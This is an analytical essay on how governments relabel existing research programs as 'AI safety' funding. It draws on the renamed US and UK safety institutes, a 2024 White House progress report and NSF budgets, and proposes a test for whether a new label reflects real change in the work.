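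Kyle did keep one concern central to AI safety, that models themselves could cause harm, not only the people who misuse them. An analyst using the government's broad 2023 definition of AI safety would still count nearly everything the institute does. The analyst would also count funding for bias research, whichever program now provides it. Kyle pointed to the department's Fairness Innovation Challenge as one such program. But an analyst who searched budgets for "AI safety institute" would miss the whole organization and record a drop in safety spending of perhaps £66 million a year.

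### The American center's appropriations

The US AI Safety Institute also changed its name in 2025, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its funding before and after the change is easier to compare because Congress specified an amount for it in the funding documents for both 2024 and 2026.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced the 2024 money as up to $10 million to establish the institute. Senate Democrats titled the announcement *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding To Establish A U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The institute was new, but the money came out of NIST's base research funds, so the title describes the institute more fairly than the funding.

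For fiscal 2026, Congress again provided up to $10 million, this time for CAISI. The amount appears in the explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee and in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). President Trump signed the act on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

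The evidence for fiscal 2025 is weaker. Cummings (2026) writes in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that the center's $10 million matched the enacted levels of both 2024 and 2025, but the article is on the website of a company that sells help with grant applications. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) is at least consistent with that claim. NIST's laboratory programs had $857.2 million in both years, then $843.9 million in 2026. The center therefore seems to have kept the same ceiling through the change of name, even though the laboratory budget fell slightly.

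| Fiscal year | Name | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI | $10 million | Enacted, according to Cummings |
| 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | CAISI | $27 million | Administration's request |
| 2027 | CAISI | Up to $15 million | House committee's recommendation |

Someone who counted spending by institute name would record $10 million for an American safety institute in 2024 and nothing in 2026, even though the amount in the budget documents stayed the same.

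An unchanged ceiling doesn't prove that the work was unchanged. NIST can spend less under a limit of "up to $10 million." In February 2025, Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who made up most of the staff because the institute was so new. An appropriation wouldn't show such losses, or a change in what the remaining staff were testing. An analyst would need staff numbers and a list of the center's projects to find out whether American safety research shrank in 2025.

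Readers can just as easily overstate a center's growth. Cummings opens by calling the $55 million for all of NIST's AI research the center's "operating budget" and its largest allocation in history, but later separates out the center's $10 million. A reader who compared the $55 million with the center's earlier $10 million would find growth of 450%, all of it from research outside the center's own allocation.

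The proposals for 2027 could produce a real increase, but some of the money may go to new work. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million and told NIST to use part of it for a grant program on hardware security and on verifying where AI chips are. The center's existing work would gain less than the full $5 million increase, and could lose money if the grants exceeded that increase.

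The center may also get a third name. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. If the bill became law as it stands, a press officer could announce $120 million for a new AI security center, even though Congress would still have to appropriate the money and the center has existed under other names since 2024.

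The House committee's plans for NIST still use the word "safety" in the heading "Open Source AI Safety". Under that heading, the committee tells NIST to consult on security risks in AI models that anyone can download, but doesn't specify any funding. The $15 million for CAISI is in a separate paragraph that doesn't use the word, so a keyword search for safety funding would miss it and return the consultation instead.

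## Budget reports that redescribe continuing programs as safety work

Governments also label research after they have paid for it. Every few years, an office collects descriptions of agencies' work, sorts them under the headings of the current strategy, and publishes them as a record of progress. A program that began as cybersecurity research can then appear in a chapter on AI safety. If the same report shows AI spending rising, readers may assume that safety research has grown too.

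In July 2024, the White House published a report of this kind, the *2020–2024 Progress Report: Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2024). In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, grouped the work of 21 agencies and offices under nine strategies. The strategies come from the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). That plan is dated May 4, 2023, so most of the period the report covers had passed before the strategies existed in that form.

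### From total AI spending to a commitment to safety

A chart near the front of the progress report shows federal AI research spending from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2024. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the growth "reflects the federal government's commitment to advancing safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI". But the chart covers all the unclassified AI research that agencies report, divided into research mainly about AI and AI work within projects mainly about something else. Neither category separates safety research from, say, weather forecasting. The chart also has no 2018 figure for the second category, which can exaggerate growth measured from that year.

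The chart therefore supports the council's sentence only if safety research grew along with the rest, and it might not have. Suppose an agency's AI budget rises from 100 million to 180 million while the share for safety falls from 10% to 5%. Spending on safety research then falls from 10 million to 9 million, even though the total is up 80%.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave other reasons for its part of the growth at the time. In *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development*, a chapter of its fiscal 2021 budget request, NSF asked for $425 million for AI research, 81% more than the actual 2019 figure of $235 million. It described a group of National AI Research Institutes as a key focus of the increase. The institutes were meant to speed up AI innovation, train researchers and help different industries use the results. NSF also planned some research on the legal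 and ethical implications of AI but didn't give this as a reason for the increase.

Trustworthy AI later became more prominent at NSF, though it remained one interest among several. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, noted that one of the seven institutes in a later group worked exclusively on trustworthy AI. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports that NSF spent more than $800 million on AI-related activities in fiscal 2023. It sorts examples of that work into trustworthy AI, the next generation of AI technology, AI for social problems and workforce training.

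This evidence comes from one agency, and the 2021 figure was a request, so it doesn't show what share of the government's total was for safety. But it suggests that much of the growth was for AI in general.

The progress report supports this. In its executive summary, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that agencies were spending substantial sums on climate change, health care, cybersecurity, defense, scientific discovery, and efficiency in sectors such as manufacturing and transportation. The list doesn't include AI safety. Immediately after linking the growth in investment to safe AI, the council wrote that the investment also showed a commitment to American leadership in AI and to economic growth. All of these commitments may have been real, but the chart doesn't show how much money went to each.

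Someone could defend the council's sentence by saying that the government wanted all of its AI to be safe, so any AI research advanced safe AI. On that reading, the sentence would be true even if the government had spent nothing on safety research.

### What "fundamental and responsible" research covers

The council made a similar argument in the report's first chapter, "Make Long-Term Investments in Fundamental and Responsible AI Research". It wrote that agencies' progress "in all relevant application areas" showed that they recognized the importance of trustworthy AI research. The examples it then gave cover nearly everything the government does with AI.

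One example is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. Its software flew simulated F-16s in dogfights, then controlled a modified F-16 in the air. The National Science and Technology Council described these flights as showing that AI agents could control a full-scale fighter jet. That is a notable advance in AI capability, but the Council's entry doesn't mention research on responsible use.

Another entry is the Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence strategy, from the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. It aims to cut the cost and time needed to design, manufacture, certify and deploy a nuclear warhead. The same chapter includes software that ranks tips sent to the FBI, a system that predicts dangerous rip currents, and a project to count new houses in satellite images.

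Some of this fits the title, because "fundamental and responsible" could cover research that is only one or the other. Theoretical research on why deep learning works, also in the chapter, is clearly fundamental. But flying a fighter and lowering the cost of a warhead are applications, so neither word fits them well.

Other entries do describe safety research. The nuclear weapons agency was also developing mathematical methods for checking whether people could trust an AI model's results. The Department of Homeland Security was studying how models become less accurate when conditions change and how attackers can fool them. The Department of Veterans Affairs tested an extra review step for AI research proposals and found that it caught some with too few protections against risk. A reader could build a reasonable list of safety research from the chapter, but only by going through it entry by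 entry.

### The chapter on safety and security

The report's fourth chapter, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", contains 20 entries from 11 agencies. The table below compares the start dates of five of its main programs with the date of the May 2023 strategy.

| Program | Start | Original or early purpose | Older than the 2023 strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | August 2017 | Guarantee the safety of autonomous machines that learn | Yes, by more than five years |
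| Semantic Forensics (DARPA) | 2020 or earlier | Detect false narratives across several kinds of media | Yes, by at least two years |
| Software Verification and Validation (NASA) | Unclear | Check software for spacecraft and aviation | Probably |
| Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (NSF) | 2018 or earlier | Protect computer systems from attack and preserve privacy | Yes, by at least four years |
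| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | 2023 | Design learning systems with strong evidence that they are safe | No earlier awards |

Assured Autonomy is older than the strategy, but it has been a safety program from the start. DARPA (2017) announced it as new research that would "guarantee safety" in systems such as driverless vehicles and drones. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that engineers had traditionally shown a machine was safe by following strict standards during development and then testing it. That approach assumes the machine won't change once in service, but a machine that keeps learning does change. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", which means checking the system's safety and correct operation throughout its life.

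The program's own researchers also used the term "AI safety". *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists among their results a community of people working on AI safety, along with workshops and a competition in verifying neural networks. DARPA (2020) justified the program much as it had three years earlier, saying that formal guarantees of safety were lagging behind machine learning.

For the 2024 report, officials chose a system that warns pilots about objects on or near a runway. It made no errors in eight test flights, which are too few to show that it would be reliable in routine use. But the work clearly belongs in a chapter on safety, and nobody had to relabel it to put it there.

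Semantic Forensics is less clearly AI safety work. Its researchers built a model that detects manipulated video, for example from slight mismatches between a speaker's lips and the sound. This can reduce harm from fake videos, so the program would count as AI safety under the UK government's broad 2023 definition. But it doesn't make the AI system that produced a video safer, and the chapter's title refers to the safety "of AI systems".

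In DARPA slides from 2020, Bill Scherlis listed Semantic Forensics under "Confidence in the information domain", beside an older program on fake images and video. Assured Autonomy was in a separate group, "AI to the mission". By 2024 both were under AI safety and security. Semantic Forensics was therefore relabeled, but only mildly, because detecting fakes had always been part of its purpose.

NASA's program checks software for space exploration and aviation, partly through formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs. The National Science and Technology Council openly described verification as vital for AI systems "and engineered systems in general". It reported that researchers had already applied formal verification to many autonomous systems, which suggests an established program, but it gave no start year.

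Similar NASA projects don't establish the date. For example, *ATTRACTOR* describes a NASA project on trust within teams of autonomous machines, intended to help regulators certify future aircraft. Its subject is close to the verification program's, but it was a different project with its own name, so treating the two as one program would be a guess.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is the clearest example of new safety research in the table. NSF launched it with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, according to ExecutiveGov. The program's rules require any claim that a system meets a safety specification to have rigorous analysis behind it, backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both. The first projects included work on machine learning algorithms that take safety into account.

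GovCIO Media reported in 2023 that the program's first awards were a month away. NSF must have asked for proposals earlier, so the call may already have been open when the White House published the strategy in May. Either way, the program wasn't an older one renamed. But an analyst counting its budget as public safety funding would need to subtract what the two philanthropic partners paid.

The chapter also includes two other new efforts, the US AI Safety Institute and Department of Homeland Security research on attacks against AI. It also lists a request for comments on AI accountability, which the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency published on April 13, 2023, three weeks before the strategy and so too early to be a response to it.

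The agencies' entries vary a lot in size and substance. The Department of Veterans Affairs wrote that it "continues to evaluate how best to incorporate" safety into its AI framework, but it didn't describe a research project. The National Science and Technology Council's summary table marks an X for each agency making "some level of effort" on a strategy, so the department gets the same X for safety as DARPA.

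Some safety research is in other chapters. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program develops defenses against attempts to fool machine learning models, which is a standard problem in AI safety. The council put it in the chapter on shared datasets, apparently because the program also publishes testing tools and data. So even a complete set of budgets for the 20 entries wouldn't give total federal spending on AI safety, since it would omit the DARPA program and include cybersecurity research unrelated to AI.

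### How the 2019 report used the same heading

The White House published the previous report in the series, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, in November 2019, under President Trump. The fourth of its eight strategies had the same title as in 2024, "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". The safety strategy goes back to the first national AI research plan in 2016, according to *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D*, an article from HFES, a professional society for human factors research.

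When DARPA started Assured Autonomy in 2017, the federal government already had a strategy for AI safety, and the program fitted it. This weakens the complaint that officials gathered old programs under a new safety heading in 2023. A program that predates the 2023 strategy wasn't a response to that version of the plan, but that doesn't show that anyone changed the program's label.

The wording around the safety chapter did change. The 2019 report's subtitle was "Advancing Artificial Intelligence R&D", and the 2024 report added "Trustworthy". The first strategy in 2019 was to make long-term investments in AI research, and the 2023 plan added "fundamental and responsible". A long-running program in the first chapter could therefore have been relabeled from AI research to responsible AI research without changing. The strategy's new title matters more for most of the money in the two reports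 than anything in the safety chapter.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy and NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace were running in the years covered by each report. DARPA described Assured Autonomy in similar terms throughout. The description of NSF's program changed more. In 2018 an NSF official said the program's research would protect "cyber systems from malicious behavior", and in 2024 the council described it as covering the full range of topics in AI safety and security.

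Bias research at the Department of Homeland Security also continued from one report to the next. In the first report (2019), the department called bias a priority and wrote that it was "applying and extending" its existing tools, which at least made it clear that it was building on older work. Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) called the report "far from specific" about bias and found no real explanation of how the department was doing this. The 2024 entries are a little more concrete and mention research to test whether biometric systems, such as face recognition, work equally well for different demographic groups.

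Both administrations credited a recent strategy with work that had begun before it. UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019) reproduces a White House press release that says agencies had made their advances "to deliver on the Trump Administration's AI R&D national strategy". That strategy dated from 2019, but the progress report covered work going back to 2016. The report's own text, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds*, was more careful. It called the entries "highlights" that were "responsive to and well-aligned with" the national plan. Programs older than the plan could be well aligned with it, but they could not have started in response to it.

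### Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace in NSF's budget

NSF's Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program (SaTC) most closely resembles the hypothetical cybersecurity program described earlier. It funds university research on network security, privacy and cryptography, and is one of NSF's largest programs. Its grantees have done more AI research over the years.

NSF was supporting trustworthy AI through SaTC well before the 2023 strategy. In October 2018 it announced $78.2 million for 225 projects, including $10 million over five years for a new Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, according to AIwire's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018). The center was a real expansion into AI, but it averaged $2 million a year, a small part of SaTC.

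| Date | Amount | What the amount covers | How NSF or the council described SaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | $78.2m | 225 projects, at least one lasting five years | Cybersecurity, with a new machine learning center |
| Fiscal 2019, actual | $110.3m | All NSF cybersecurity and privacy research | Part of cybersecurity |
| Fiscal 2021, request | $106.2m | All NSF cybersecurity and privacy research | Part of cybersecurity, with AI among its main subjects |
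| July 2024, progress report | None given | | Not specific to AI, but listed under AI safety and security |
| Fiscal 2027, request | | | An agency-wide investment separate from AI |

None of these amounts is SaTC's own annual budget. The 2018 figure is the total value of a group of awards, some of which would be spent over several years. The next two figures are annual but include other cybersecurity research. Plotted together, the three figures would appear to show SaTC growing by 41% in a year and then shrinking by 4%, but neither change describes the program.

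In the request for 2021, NSF wrote that SaTC would study AI and machine learning, including attacks designed to fool a model, but it reported the money under cybersecurity and privacy. This was the usual practice. In NITRD's *FY2019 Cybersecurity R&D Roadmap*, agencies reported their cybersecurity programs in that budget category and matched them to the aims of a separate national plan for cybersecurity research. A grant to protect an AI model from attack could therefore count as progress under both the cybersecurity plan and the AI plan. This overlap is not a problem when describing research, but adding the two plans' budgets together would count the grant twice.

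If NSF had moved SaTC into its AI category, it could have added up to $106 million to its AI request without paying for any more research. It didn't do so in 2021, and its fiscal 2027 request still listed SaTC separately from AI. The July 2024 report changed how the government described the program, but NSF doesn't seem to have moved the program's budget. Some of the money may still be in the government's AI total, because the chart includes AI work within programs that are mainly about other subjects.

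The National Science and Technology Council disclosed the main problem with listing SaTC as AI safety research in the entry itself, writing that SaTC was "not an AI-specific program" but supported projects on AI safety and security, from detecting deepfakes to making models less likely to invent false statements. Readers can therefore tell that the whole program should not be counted as AI safety, but the entry doesn't give the share that should.

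NSF's general language about AI did move toward trustworthiness. The Federation of American Scientists observed that in its fiscal 2024 request, the foundation made advancing "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" its main aim, whereas in earlier years it had emphasized AI's future uses. The Federation saw new programs such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as evidence of a real shift. That conclusion is reasonable for those programs, but it doesn't apply to SaTC, which NSF was funding years before the wording changed.

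More recently, NSF has presented research on similar problems as national security work. NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, a joint program "to catalyze breakthroughs in AI for national security", in close collaboration with CAISI. The two agencies want AI that is more reliable and predictable when the stakes are high, understandable to its operators, and secure against enemy interference. Assured Autonomy had some of the same aims in 2017.

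### Fair and unfair criticisms of the 2024 report

The council has a good defense against the charge that it rebadged these programs. It set out to describe what agencies were doing under each strategy, and a program doesn't have to be new to serve a strategy. It also gave no total for the safety chapter and no amount for any of the 20 entries, so it didn't present any sum as safety spending.

The National Science and Technology Council also told readers that it had chosen the entries with "an emphasis on efforts undertaken following the release" of the 2023 plan, which implies that some of the work was older. It said the report wasn't exhaustive and noted the "continuity in federal AI R&D strategy across multiple Administrations". Footnotes link many of the programs to their own web pages, where readers could look for more of their history. Officials who wanted to pass off old programs as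 new would probably have left out those links and the remark about SaTC.

The defense is weaker on dates, because at least three of the five main programs in the safety chapter are older than the 2023 plan. That is hard to reconcile with an emphasis on later work. The council described the overall picture as a "comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update", but DARPA can't have started Assured Autonomy in response to a plan that was nearly six years away. The remark about continuity doesn't fully correct this, because it refers to the government's strategy and doesn't identify any continuing programs. Listing each program's start year would have solved the problem.

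The sentence about growth is harder to defend. It is the only place where the council linked an amount of money to safety, and the money was for all federal AI research, including the fighter jets and warheads. This isn't quite rebadging, because the council didn't call the total safety spending or present any old program as new. But a reader who sees the spending chart on page 4 and the list of safety programs on page 23 could easily conclude that the growth had paid for those programs. The report doesn't support that conclusion, and the 2021 request is evidence against it for SaTC. NSF asked for 81% more for AI than it had spent in 2019, and 4% less for the category that included SaTC.

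## Why agencies relabel, and when a new label marks a real change

The 2024 progress report had to show what 21 agencies were doing to carry out a strategy that was 14 months old. A new research program can take longer than that to make its first awards, so it isn't surprising that several programs in the safety chapter were older than the strategy. Agencies often face the same problem on a shorter deadline. When the public becomes worried about AI, political leaders want to respond within weeks, but new research money takes a year or more to arrive.

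The White House usually tells US agencies its research priorities more than a year before the budget year they apply to. The President's request to Congress isn't due until early February, according to the Computing Research Association's *Biden Administration Releases R&D Priorities Memo for Next Year’s Budget Request* (2023). The White House issued its priorities for fiscal 2027 in September 2025, and 14 months later Congress still hadn't settled that year's funding. An agency that does get new money must then write a call for proposals, wait for applications and choose the winners.

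A press office can rewrite the description of an existing program in an afternoon, without a vote in Congress or new staff, and can change it back if the public loses interest. The program's managers usually have a reason to cooperate, because a program is easier to defend when it matches a current priority.

### What the White House asks agencies to report

The annual priorities memo makes this incentive part of the budget process. Young and Prabhakar (2023), in *Multi-Agency Research and Development Priorities for the FY 2025 Budget*, put trustworthy AI first on their list for fiscal 2025. They told agencies to address the priorities within the budget levels the White House had already given them, and to each attach an addendum that "details how each request level addresses these priorities".

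An agency therefore had to show activity under the heading of trustworthy AI without counting on extra money. It could cut other research to pay for new safety work, and Young and Prabhakar warned that agencies would have to make clear choices. Or it could look for existing programs that fit, which is much easier and which the memo didn't rule out. Agencies could also expect public credit, since the White House planned to highlight the investments in a volume of the President's budget.

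The memo's timing made new work even less likely. It came out on August 17, 2023. Lewis-Burke Associates' *Policy Update* (2023) noted that this was later than usual and that the memo might have less effect because agencies were already far along in drafting their requests. An agency with a nearly finished request could still write the addendum, but would mostly have had continuing programs to put in it.

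Executive orders create similar pressure. In *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of federal grant notices, Bateyko and Levy (2025) recount that President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed several agencies to prioritize AI funding. President Trump rescinded that order in early 2025 and replaced it with one about removing barriers to AI innovation. NIST later cited the new order as one of its reasons for "reorienting" a consortium it had set up for AI safety.

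Agencies can also relabel research under headings other than safety. Kratsios and Vought's memo for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), asked agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as a central priority and to note their proposed contributions in their budget submissions. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. It had no defined budget when President Trump launched it in November 2025. In July 2026, the government pledged $5 billion, which would cover 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, while federal research funding as a whole was due to fall in 2027. The pledge therefore doesn't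 mean the government is spending $5 billion more on research, though some of the projects may be new.

### How researchers adapt to the heading

Researchers have their own reasons to accept a new label. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) studies umbrella terms, which are broad names such as "nanotechnology" that link many kinds of research to something society wants. Politicians can use an umbrella term to justify a budget, and scientists can use it to ask for a share of that budget.

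In the 1990s many scientists who worked at very small scales called their field materials science or chemistry. After President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, scientists emphasized nanotechnology more in their funding proposals, and more research centers added the word to their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Some of this growth reflected new science, but a chemist could also join the field by changing a title. Rip and Voß write that scientists anticipate what policymakers want and adjust their proposals "in terms of content, and definitely in terms of terminology".

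*The politics of buzzwords at the interface of technoscience, market and society* (Bensaude-Vincent, 2014) describes a similar vocabulary of "fashionable stereotyped phrases" around new technologies, including "responsible innovation" and "green technology". "Responsible AI" would fit the list.

A new label marks a real change if researchers change their work as well as their words, and there is some evidence that they do. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities and found that adapting to funders affected the content of their research, including its quality and how innovative it was. The effect varied because leading scientists used different strategies from their colleagues. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares biomedical researchers in privately funded centers with those in an ordinary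 department at the same Danish university, and finds that scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask For Money*, cites earlier evidence that researchers who compete for grants tend to fit their plans to funding programs and avoid risky projects.

However, most of this evidence is about competition for money in general, and relabeling a program is a much weaker intervention. In a review of the field, Gläser and Laudel concluded that little was known about how the governance of research affects its content. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, lists changing the content of research as only one of four kinds of response. Researchers can also, for example, look for money elsewhere or use what they have differently. A new safety label could change the research under it, but an analyst shouldn't assume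 that it has.

### When "safety" became a liability

Agencies and researchers have the same incentive to drop a label that becomes unpopular. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The US government hadn't invited staff from its AI Safety Institute to the summit. A former senior Commerce Department official, speaking to Axios, warned against being "allergic" to the word "safety". A few months later, the government removed the word from the institute's name.

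Much of the research remained a government priority under other names. Vought and Kratsios (2025) didn't use "trustworthy" or "safety" in the AI paragraph of their September memo, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, but they asked for research on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and on ways to control AI systems and make them robust against attack. A university group working on these problems could have applied for "trustworthy AI" money in 2023 and "American leadership" money in 2025 with much the same proposal.

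Climate research provides better evidence of how people reword individual projects. The number of NSF grants mentioning "climate change" in their titles or abstracts fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to an analysis by the news organization Grist, reported in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). Part of the fall occurred because NSF approved fewer climate grants, but mentions of "extreme weather" rose, which suggests that some researchers had only changed their wording. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, said that grants obviously about climate change got through "with no problem" if they avoided the phrase.

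Ford's team also had to reword a proposal it had written under the previous administration. In late 2024, the team applied to NSF to study how climate conditions could affect farming in the Midwest, and included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. When NSF reviewed the proposal, it asked the team to remove that line and confirm that they would talk to "all American farmers", then approved the grant in April 2025.

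In the same report, an anonymous scientist at the Department of Agriculture said the department had labeled an initiative on growing plants without soil as climate research to satisfy the Biden administration, although it "really didn't have anything to do with climate change". The Trump administration then eliminated every project with "CC", for climate change, in front of its name, and this one lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is one person's account, but it is a clear example of relabeling without a change in the work. Other agencies have also canceled grants over particular words. Higher Ed Dive reports that the National Institutes of Health cut at least $2.6 million from projects that used the phrase "structural racism".

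In 2026 concern about AI safety returned to official policy, though officials mostly used other words for it. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described a sharp change in the White House's approach. In a June order, President Trump asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's headline was *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), but The Washington Times (2026) found that the order itself used the language of cybersecurity and national defense.

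By late September officials had adopted a new term, "super intelligence." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported on another order, and by November the former AI Safety Institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) still called it the "U.S. center for AI safety" in a headline. Research funding hasn't followed the same course. Kratsios and Vought's July 2026 memo doesn't list AI safety as a research priority, so agencies currently have more to gain from describing a robustness program as a contribution to AI for science.

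### The case for relabeling

One argument for relabeling is that older research often bears on AI safety. An engineer who has spent ten years making image recognition more robust may know more about how AI systems fail than someone who joined the field after the Bletchley summit. A government that counted only projects already called "AI safety" would overlook that engineer's work and might pay someone else to repeat it.

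People also relabeled earlier work as nanotechnology. The inventors of the scanning tunneling microscope won a Nobel Prize in 1986, and Rip and Voß point out that neither the prize's press release nor their acceptance speech mentioned nanotechnology. People later counted the microscope among the field's great achievements. The label was new, but the microscope was clearly relevant to nanotechnology.

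A shared heading can also help agencies work together. In 1997, Mihail Roco, NSF's adviser on nanotechnology, organized a meeting to connect separate programs across the US government. The meeting led to a working group that drew up the plan for the nanotechnology initiative. Rip and Voß found it striking that so many agencies "not known for their willingness to collaborate" joined in. A shared AI safety heading might similarly help the managers of a cybersecurity program and a robotics program discover that they are both funding methods to test neural networks.

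Once a program has a label, officials can use that label to ask for different work in the next funding round. A Dutch nanotechnology consortium, NanoNed, received public money from 2003 to 2010 mainly for basic research with some possible applications. Its successor, NanoNextNL, had to relate much of its research to energy, water, health and food. Politicians also pressed it to spend 15% of its budget on research related to the possible risks of nanotechnology. Some of the new emphasis may have been wording, but spending 15% of a budget on risks changes the work a program does. An agency that loosely labels a program AI safety this year could make similar demands of it in three years.

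Relabeling may also let useful work continue. Ethan Roberts, a union president at the Department of Agriculture's research division, told Grist that careful wording "allows for scientists to keep doing the work". The AI Safety Institute kept testing models after it became a center without "safety" in its name, and it still had people who knew how to do such testing when the White House became interested in it in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, thought the government might build on the center's existing evaluations to carry out the June order. The new name may have helped the center survive, though there is no way to be sure.

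I think of these as good reasons to relabel a program.

An agency can relabel a program for any of these reasons without presenting its money as new. An official can list a cybersecurity program under AI safety, invite its manager to the coordination meetings, and still write that its funding hasn't changed.

If officials leave that out, safety funding appears to grow even though nobody does more safety work. A legislator who hears that the invented agency is spending 10 million on AI safety may decide that the problem is being handled and vote against money for a new testing group. Relabeling can then result in less safety research than there would otherwise have been. The argument about steering future awards is also a prediction, and it comes true only if the agency later changes what it asks for, which outsiders can check.

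### A test for real change in the work

The most useful documents to compare are the program's calls for proposals from before and after the new label. Bateyko and Levy explain that a US grant notice must include a program description, review criteria, restrictions and eligibility requirements. An agency can rewrite the description without changing how it chooses winners. In one NIST grant for making indoor maps with lasers, for example, the description set out goals and standards that the review criteria didn't repeat.

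Funding notices have often mentioned AI only in the program description. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices that civilian agencies published between 2009 and 2024, and identified 407 funding opportunities that paid for AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programs had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. A change in the criteria is therefore stronger evidence of a real change in the program than a new description is.

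| Evidence | Suggests a real change | Suggests only a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Asks for different work, or excludes work it used to fund | Lists the same topics under a new introduction |
| Review criteria | Reviewers score proposals on safety | Reviewers use the same scoring as before |
| Staff | The agency brings in people with different expertise | The same people run the program |
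| Award abstracts | Grantees study new questions or use new methods | Grantees describe the same methods in new terms |

A new label marks a real change if the program now funds a significant amount of work that couldn't have won funding under the old call, or no longer funds work that used to win it. Two NIST projects that dropped "safety" from their names illustrate the test. Neither is a grant program, so their agreements with outside organizations take the place of calls for proposals.

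In 2025, NIST changed what it asked members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium to do, as well as how it described the work. NIST had announced the consortium in 2023 and brought together more than 280 organizations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. In the first half of 2025, it sent its partners a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’* compares this agreement with the old one. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It had also removed the task of developing tools for authenticating content and labeling synthetic content, and added a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

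NIST didn't rename the group until May 2026, when it became the NIST AI Consortium. Its new focus includes AI adoption and promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Existing members could stay without reapplying but had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, MeriTalk reports. The consortium still works on testing and evaluation. An analyst who compared only the months before and after the renaming would have missed the changes made in 2025.

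The institute's model testing changed much less. It began under Biden, and the center continued to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and were still running in May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the new administration's directives, so some details of the tests may differ, but the main task was the same.

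Anyone judging the center by its staffing would have concluded that it had changed much more. The administration had targeted the institute for firings, and one director reportedly left after four days. By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Without publications, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the center's work has changed since it got its third name.

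### What the test misses

Award abstracts are less reliable than they look, because applicants write them for reviewers. A keyword search would detect the change in Ford's proposal, even though the research stayed the same. An analyst should compare the methods and the systems under study, which are harder to change just for appearances. Some cases are unclear even then. Roberts described turning a study of how weather conditions affect a crop disease into a study of the disease under those conditions. The experiments might stay the same, or the new focus might lead to different ones.

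The test also can't show that the label caused a change. Grantees in a cybersecurity program may start studying AI because hospitals and banks have started using it. Comparing dates can help. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, tracked promotional words in National Institutes of Health funding calls from 1992 to 2020 and compared them with the trend in grant applications. An analyst could make the same comparison for safety terms. If grantees took up a subject before it appeared in the calls, the agency was probably following the field.

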